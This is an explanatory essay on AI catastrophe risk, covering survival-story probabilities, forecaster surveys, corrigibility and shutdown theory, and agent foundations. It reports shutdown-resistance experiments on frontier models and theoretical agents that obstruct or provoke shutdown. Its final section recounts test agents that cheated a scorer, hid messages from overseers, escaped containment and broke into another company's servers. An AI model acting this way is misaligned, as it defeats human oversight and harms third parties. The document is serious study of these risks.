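*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, very powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people. In the oversight story, some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

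They treat the four as layers of protection, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. Destruction, which here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, requires all four layers to fail. Its probability is therefore the product of their chances of failing, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have already failed. The table gives their illustrative estimates, and the last column follows from the same multiplication.

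| Outlook | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Chance of destruction | Risk removed by one more point of success in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.001 points |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 0.125 points |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 0.36 points |
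| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 0.53 points |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 0.73 points |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who puts the danger below 5% has to be quite confident in particular survival stories. The last column matters more for choosing projects. An improvement in oversight helps only in worlds where the other three layers have failed, so the same improvement is worth 729 times as much to the pessimist as to the strong optimist. People may therefore agree on how well a shutdown system would work and still disagree about whether it is worth building.

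Common-cause failure makes this multiplication easy to get wrong. Suppose an assumption behind all four layers is false in half of all possible worlds, and each layer fails 90% of the time in those worlds and 10% of the time in the others. Each layer's overall failure rate is then 50%, like the moderate optimist's, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%, more than five times the 6.25% in the table. The product should use each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier layers have failed, which is about 90% for the fourth layer.

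Each story also calls for different work. A technical plateau calls for little work on preventing extinction, while oversight requires better detection and reliable ways to disable a system. The alignment story supports technical research and, according to Cappelen and colleagues, treating AI systems well enough that they have less reason for conflict. Some of these recommendations conflict, because a cultural plateau may depend on an accident that frightens people into a ban, and oversight prevents accidents.

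They illustrate the conflict with an imagined history. In 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest some work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident or near miss to win a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since stopping one certainly saves lives and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

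### Whether safety work can make a failure worse

A companion paper takes this worry much further. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, begin with a rock climber who is bound to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, and a fall from there could kill her. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

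1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the likely result.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is likely to have reached by its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should withhold the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion almost everyone finds implausible. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterilised scalpel doesn't later become more dangerous.

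Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The paper gives three answers. First, every safety measure depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code or the device that cuts the power. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection because each improvement requires more precision, whereas causing damage does not. Third, even if safety keeps pace on average, it will sometimes fall behind, and one lapse with a powerful enough system would be fatal.

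These answers are less decisive than they look. A constant risk of 1% per decade adds up to about a 95% chance of disaster over 3,000 years, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never reaches 2%. The optimist needs the risk to keep falling quickly, but not to reach zero. The disagreement is therefore about whether the bottlenecks keep the risk above some minimum. Cappelen and colleagues think it realistic that they do, but give no evidence about how high that minimum is.

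Others object to focusing on the first failure. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but respond that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and an early one might make them less likely.

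That response shifts the argument from logic to evidence. Let p₁ be the chance of a large disaster if a small one happens first, and p₀ the chance if a safety measure prevents the small one. Prevention costs lives on average only if

(p₀ − p₁) × deaths in the large disaster > deaths in the small one.

For the terrorist, p₀ and p₁ are equal, so prevention is right. If the small disaster kills 10,000 people and the large one 10 million, allowing the small disaster leads to fewer expected deaths once it lowers the risk of the large one by more than 0.1 percentage points. That is a small reduction, so the paradox deserves serious attention even from people who reject its first premise. But the argument depends on an accident making people stop or slow down, and they often don't. Cappelen and colleagues point out in their work on survival stories that road accidents kill over a million people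 a year, and cars have continued to get bigger. Preventing the small disaster may also teach engineers something that helps prevent the large one, which would lower p₀.

Another reply recommends reducing the damage from failure instead of preventing failure. This is closest to the case for food stocks and other forms of resilience. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary efforts of this kind, but they doubt that any could cope with a final catastrophe. They add that such efforts might make the date of failure more variable, which raises the expected damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. For example, if damage is the square of the number of years until failure, a certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The mathematics is sound, but they give no reason to think that food stocks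 would make the date of failure more variable.

The paradox applies most strongly to measures that give developers the confidence to build more powerful systems. A shutdown switch could work like the climber's chalk if a company treated it as permission to take more risk, whereas a sealed refuge that the company never thinks about could not. Some people also defend safety work with a tiny chance of success because it might save everything. Cappelen and colleagues are unconvinced because near misses become more dangerous as AI grows more powerful, which makes it unwise to pursue an unlikely success when narrowly missing it could do harm.

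### What forecasters expect

All of these arguments depend on probabilities. To collect some, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

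By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These were short-range questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well, so their records so far don't help us decide between 6% and 1%.

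Estimates of very small probabilities are especially unreliable. In a related survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. Specialists are probably less susceptible, but nobody in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement could say by how much. The wording of one question could therefore affect the expected value of preparing for an unlikely world more than everything else in the formula.

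The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's newer panel, which asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

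| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such numbers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an MIT study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify even if it killed nobody.

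AI has also moved faster than some forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Paul Christiano's estimates are far higher than the panel's. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in control and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. Days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano*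 (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his three-year estimate as nearly 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

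Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he had changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The panel answered before that happened. The two sets of figures also measure different things, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. Still, at 10% a year, takeover is no longer a tail scenario in the ordinary sense.

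### The missing probabilities

Even Christiano's figures don't provide the P(s) needed for a tail bet, because they cover takeover in general. Evaluating a measure for a world without warnings requires the probability of a takeover that comes without warning. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his concern that an AI system could obscure what was happening while a government tried to shut it down. He gave no numerical probability for either.

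In the closest survey on continuity, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked just eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress might accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Their answers don't establish how likely a discontinuity is.

The 2026 panel's forecasts bear more directly on warnings and governments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But not every harmful event would serve as a warning, and restricting one release is much easier than stopping a system that has escaped.

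If we assume, generously, that the two forecasts covered the same period and did measure warnings and working governments, there is a 38% chance of no warning and a 50% chance of no government action. Multiplying them to get 19% would be a mistake, because governments may be much less likely to act if nothing has gone wrong. Based on those two numbers alone, the chance of having neither a warning nor government action could be anywhere from zero to 38%. That range includes the 6% probability that the tail bet in the opening example needed to match ordinary safety work.

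## Mathematical theory: agent foundations as a bet on having one attempt

Engineers usually learn how to make a machine safe by studying how earlier versions failed. If AI capability jumps, they may not get that chance, because the first system able to cause a catastrophe could have abilities that no earlier system had. For example, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to program a simple system to shut down when someone presses a button. This becomes difficult when a system can disable the button, persuade people not to press it, or build another system without one. Engineers could successfully shut down weaker systems a thousand times without encountering this problem.

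A theorem does not depend on experience with earlier AI systems. Supporters of agent foundations are betting that, before AI capabilities jump, people can prove which kinds of agent accept shutdown and build systems that satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIRI, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study an agent that gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent "prefers" one action to another if the first has a higher expected utility.

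The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal work. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want an off switch. Another function, U_S, rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down when someone presses the button
2. has no incentive to prevent a press
3. has no incentive to cause a press
4. builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
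5. otherwise pursues U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_S if someone presses the button and U_N if nobody does. It goes wrong when the agent values one case more than the other. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the agent can leave the button alone or give up 10 units of utility to change the chance that someone presses it.

| Action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 150 | Expected utility with the correction below |
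|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 50% | 60 | 125 | 100 |
| Obstruct the button | 90 | 10% | 83 | 96 | 90 |
| Provoke a press | 90 | 90% | 27 | 144 | 90 |

If shutdown is worth 20, the agent obstructs the button. If it is worth 150, the agent tries to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do so by deliberately causing harm. Setting the value at exactly 100 would work only until the agent's prospects changed. An agent that won a lottery, for example, would have more to lose from being shut down and would start to resist.

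Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the value automatically. Let a₁ be the agent's first action, o what it observes next (including whether anyone has pressed the button), and a₂ its final action. The combined utility function is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone does,

with the correction term

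f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

E is the expected value given the first action and whether the button is pressed. The correction subtracts what the agent expects from shutting down and adds what it would have expected from carrying on. Suppose shutdown is worth 20. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 20 = 80, so it expects 100 with or without a press. If it interferes in either direction, f is 70 and it expects 90. Interfering now loses the agent 10 units and gains it nothing. The correction also does not depend on a₂, so it cannot change the agent's best final action after a press, which is still to shut down.

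The correction also rewards the agent for damaging its own off switch. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Adding a stop command takes effort worth 1 unit, and leaving it out would make a shutdown 1,000 units worse, because the machines would keep running.

| Software | Expected U_N without a press | Expected U_S after a press | Correction f | Total expected utility |
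|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 99 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| Without a stop command | 100 | −980 | 1,080 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop command to save 1 unit, and would do so even if the harm were a million units. The method therefore fails the fourth condition completely.

It also creates an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The expected value of U_N without a press is then 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. A more powerful agent could arrange its own shutdown after every bad outcome, perhaps by threatening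 to do damage.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but that the successor problem was more fundamental to the method. They also found "shut down" hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it stopped its cranes at once, but taking the building down safely could keep the agent running for days.

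A few pages of algebra exposed the faults in utility indifference without anyone having to build a dangerous system. The proposal looks sensible, and an experiment on a weak system with one button and no ability to build successors would probably have supported it. Finding a design without faults is much harder than finding a fault in this one.

### Shutdown research since 2015

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem and its six assumptions. Most are ordinary requirements of consistent choice, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects without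 a press to its prospects after one will reliably try to prevent the press.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so a system with even moderate concern for people's wishes may prefer to stop. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring after a jump in capability, when people may not have been able to check whether the system has that concern.

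Experiments give some support to Thorstad's view. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. But none of the tasks could do serious harm, and these models are well behind those of late 2026. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any recorded run of an AI agent into a shutdown test, which should at least broaden the evidence.

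In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose a new design, an AI system whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system should switch itself off if it becomes dangerously capable, so the goal would work as a tripwire. The obvious worry, listed in the table above, is that the system will misbehave so that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

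Thornley's own proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but does not try to get more time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version in small grid-based games, where agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible length:

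neutrality = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l).

The agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length. Thorstad replies that this makes them worse at their work. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A company that didn't fear a catastrophe would have little reason to accept this loss.

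Nayebi's design gives up on a single reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind, which includes environments where the agent can tamper with its reward. The alternative is to add up five separate utilities:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

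Nayebi's design rewards an agent for five things, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for a human decision, and later theorems extend the guarantee to agents that make copies of themselves.

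Real systems would have to learn these utilities from data, so Nayebi also proves that the chance of failure in one round is at most Cε, where C is a constant that depends on the weights and ε combines errors in planning with errors in the learned utilities. The bound depends on the largest error over every possible history, including situations that never came up in training. After a jump in capability, nobody would know how large that error is. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever become disobedient after an attacker has modified it, although checks over a fixed number of steps are feasible.

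*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five original conditions, with an extension for successors. In 2015, no proposal met all five. Several now meet most or all of them in theory, and the disagreement is now about whether their assumptions would hold in a real system and how much the proposals would reduce performance.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

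An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code has to decide whether to trust something it cannot fully predict. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI studied this problem for agents that rely on logical proof and found an obstacle that would arise even if every agent were well designed.

Suppose that agent A takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. A wants to build agent B, which uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. A cannot check all of B's future actions in advance, and B would be of little use if it could. What A needs is a general guarantee that whenever B proves an action safe, the action really is safe. If Prov(X) means "the axioms prove X", then A has to prove

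Prov(X) → X

for every statement X of the form "this action is safe".

Martin Löb showed in 1955, using a sentence that refers to itself, that if a system with enough arithmetic proves Prov(X) → X, it also proves X. The formula Prov(X) → X looks harmless because anyone who accepts the axioms presumably thinks that whatever they prove is true.

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to Prov(L) → X. (Gödel had shown how to build such sentences.)
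2. Suppose the axioms prove L. Then they also prove Prov(L) → X. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so they prove Prov(L) too, and the two together give X. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(X).
3. By assumption, the system also proves Prov(X) → X. Combining this with the previous step gives Prov(L) → X.
4. That is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
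5. Since it has proved L, it can prove Prov(L), and X follows from step 3.

A can therefore prove that B would be right about an action only if A can already prove that the action is safe. If A could prove that B would be right about every action, it could also "prove" that every action is safe, including releasing a deadly virus. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer. A may be able to trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker successor, and each generation could prove less than the last.

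*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one way round the obstacle, which is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. A can then check each proof before acting, but loses most of the benefit of an independent successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and constructs two that remain consistent.

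The obstacle might also not apply to real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic, and that is even more true now. Nobody has trained a language model to act only on proofs. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but for years nobody turned this into a positive result.

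*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers preliminary theorems of that kind. They concern when a property "tiles", meaning that an agent with the property has no reason to remove it from its later self. The agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. If the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and its success depends only on its behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later self's decisions.

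Agents that decide one step at a time are more realistic, but the proof for them needs a further assumption, roughly that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. The theorems also do not rule out that an agent could be indifferent to modifying itself and so might drop a safeguard for no reason.

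### Logical induction and the problem of finite time

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be equally certain of both. But a real reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

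Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, define good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty by comparing beliefs to prices. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a 60% probability on day n has to buy or sell its share for 60 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles some of the bets. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits from its prices. ("Efficient" means that the time needed to compute the strategy grows no faster than some power of the number of days.)

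Suppose that every day the reasoner prices a new statement and its opposite at 60 cents each. A trader can sell both for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out $1, so the trader makes 20 cents a day without risk. A reasoner that did this forever would violate the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader has nothing worth buying or selling. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one over time, and each day it sets prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing worth buying or selling.

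Many good properties follow from this one criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It learns to assign about 10% probability to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large and the digits are hard to predict. It often recognises patterns in mathematical facts long before anyone could prove them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. The algorithm has twelve of the seventeen properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner.

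These guarantees cover only what happens eventually. The criterion allows a trader to make 20 cents a day for a million days, because the profit is large but not unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not rule out any particular mistake on any particular day, including the day when a very powerful system makes its first important decision. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant for a world with only one attempt. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about.

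### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

If powerful AI is only a few years away, people are unlikely to close these gaps unaided. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that they should work on such theory anyway, because AI systems may be able to finish it. With a partial theory, people can ask for specific work and rely less on an AI system's judgement about which problems matter. Nesov thinks this argument applies especially to agent foundations, which may have no practical use for decades if research continues at a human pace.

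In the comments on Nesov's essay, Nikola Jurkovic objected that somebody has to decide to spend AI labour on the theory. Jurkovic argued that AI companies' systems probably won't pursue a line of research if the companies' heads don't respect it, so researchers should put more effort into credibility. John Wentworth replied that outsiders can use the best public models. Others doubted that this would last, because companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling their strongest models. If progress speeds up, being 90 days behind could matter as much as the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

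So far, Wentworth's reply has held up fairly well. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Sanjeev Khanna and two other computer scientists used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra to solve a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They credited the main ideas entirely to the AI. But the commenters expected access to become scarce once a company had fully automated its research, and none had done so at that point.

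Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines make long-range research about ten times less useful, since theory takes time away from work on existing models or policy. That discount would cut the value of the invented tail bet in the previous section from 0.0015 to 0.00015, a twelfth of the value of ordinary safety work. Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it supports continuing the work they already do. Another objection was that the AIs doing the research may be untrustworthy, in which case people would be asking a possibly misaligned system to write the theory of how to align it.

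### Whether anyone would use a finished theory

Some alignment researchers complain that nearly all the rival approaches depend on a slow takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes along the way. They say the field has mostly stopped trying to find out whether takeoff will be slow, and works on methods that require a slow takeoff because those methods are easier to make progress on. Google DeepMind's reliance on approximate continuity fits this complaint, though the company at least states the assumption openly.

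Even critics who share this concern doubt that agent foundations is the answer. A company that has both a difficult theory that works in any takeoff and a much easier method that works only in a slow one may well choose the easier method. The theory would then be unnecessary if takeoff is slow and unused if it is fast. It would make a difference only if it beat the easier methods even in a slow takeoff, or if someone produced strong enough evidence of a fast takeoff to change companies' plans. The critics consider both unlikely.

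This is a stronger objection than the mathematical gaps, because better mathematics alone would not answer it. A theory would probably be most useful if governments had stopped the race and researchers had time to apply it, perhaps with help from AI systems of moderate ability. But then agent foundations would depend on working governments, which a tail bet was not supposed to need. If a halt gave researchers that time, they could also wait until then to start the slow work. The main reason to start earlier is that people who already understand the theory would be better at checking what AI systems produced.

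MIRI's change of priorities is also significant evidence against the bet, since few organisations had more reason to believe in it. MIRI published both *Corrigibility* and *Logical Induction*, and for years it was the main organisation working on agent foundations. At the end of 2020 it announced that a newer research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would now put policy and communications ahead of technical research, mainly because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It had also found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than it had expected. It did not conclude that the mathematics was wrong. The Off Switch proposal by Barnett and Scher belongs to this later period.

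### What AI-written proofs change

When MIRI changed course, only people could do this mathematics. As late as September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been a central open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s.

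The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but the permanent still differs only in having no minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant of an n × n grid in a number of steps that grows like a power of n. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof rules out such growth for the permanent. Any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every power of n.

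Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that such checking used to require teams of volunteers. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, but its system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Even so, proofs are now much easier to produce than they were when Soares and colleagues called corrigibility "wide-open".

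This helps agent foundations in two ways. A researcher who proposes a new definition of corrigibility could ask an AI system to look for a counterexample like the coin and the mechanical arm, and perhaps have one the same day. Lean also partly answers the worry about untrustworthy AI researchers, because people can check a proof by machine without trusting whoever wrote it.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is about the right thing, though. Leslie Valiant formulated VP ≠ VNP decades before any AI could prove it. People also supplied the statement in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), which describes AI settling a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Agent foundations has few questions as well defined as these. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a shutdown or as manipulation, and a trained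 neural network has no line of code that specifies U_N.

VP ≠ VNP also shows that a theorem about a simplified model may reveal little about the real target. Many computer scientists had hoped it would be a step towards proving P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But the theorem covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications, and ordinary computers may be able to do more. Fortnow thinks settling P versus NP remains far out of reach. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%. A proof that an idealised agent accepts shutdown might be similarly weak evidence about a trained network.

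A theorem's assumptions can also fail. Computer scientists had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a minimum on how long a computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a proof that the hypothesis is false. The derivations remained valid but no longer established their conclusions. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat existing methods in practice. A safety theorem could likewise fail by resting on a false assumption or by describing a method too slow to use.

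Automated proofs therefore make Nesov's argument more convincing for the part of the work that machines can check, and leave the choice of definitions as the main bottleneck. They also make the bet easier to evaluate. Until recently, supporters could blame slow progress on a shortage of mathematicians. If AI systems can prove almost any well-posed theorem in the field and, after a few years, nobody has found a definition of corrigibility that engineers can check in a trained network, that would be a good reason to fund other work instead.

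## Evidence from real incidents: whether warnings come and are acted on

The case for preparing for a world without warnings is weaker if warnings arrive in time and people act on them. Nearly all the evidence on this came from laboratory tests until July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models left an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

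OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could break into software. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. From 11 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, all without any person telling them to do so.

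Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated in this way and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. Some agents looked at the message board, judged the activity wrong and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

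The agents were trying to get a high score on the test. Most had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, more than seven weeks before the security alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. Staff repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and then restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of the repair did not know how important the messages were. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

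### How the public found out

Hugging Face itself detected and contained the break-in, and announced it on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July and went public the next day.

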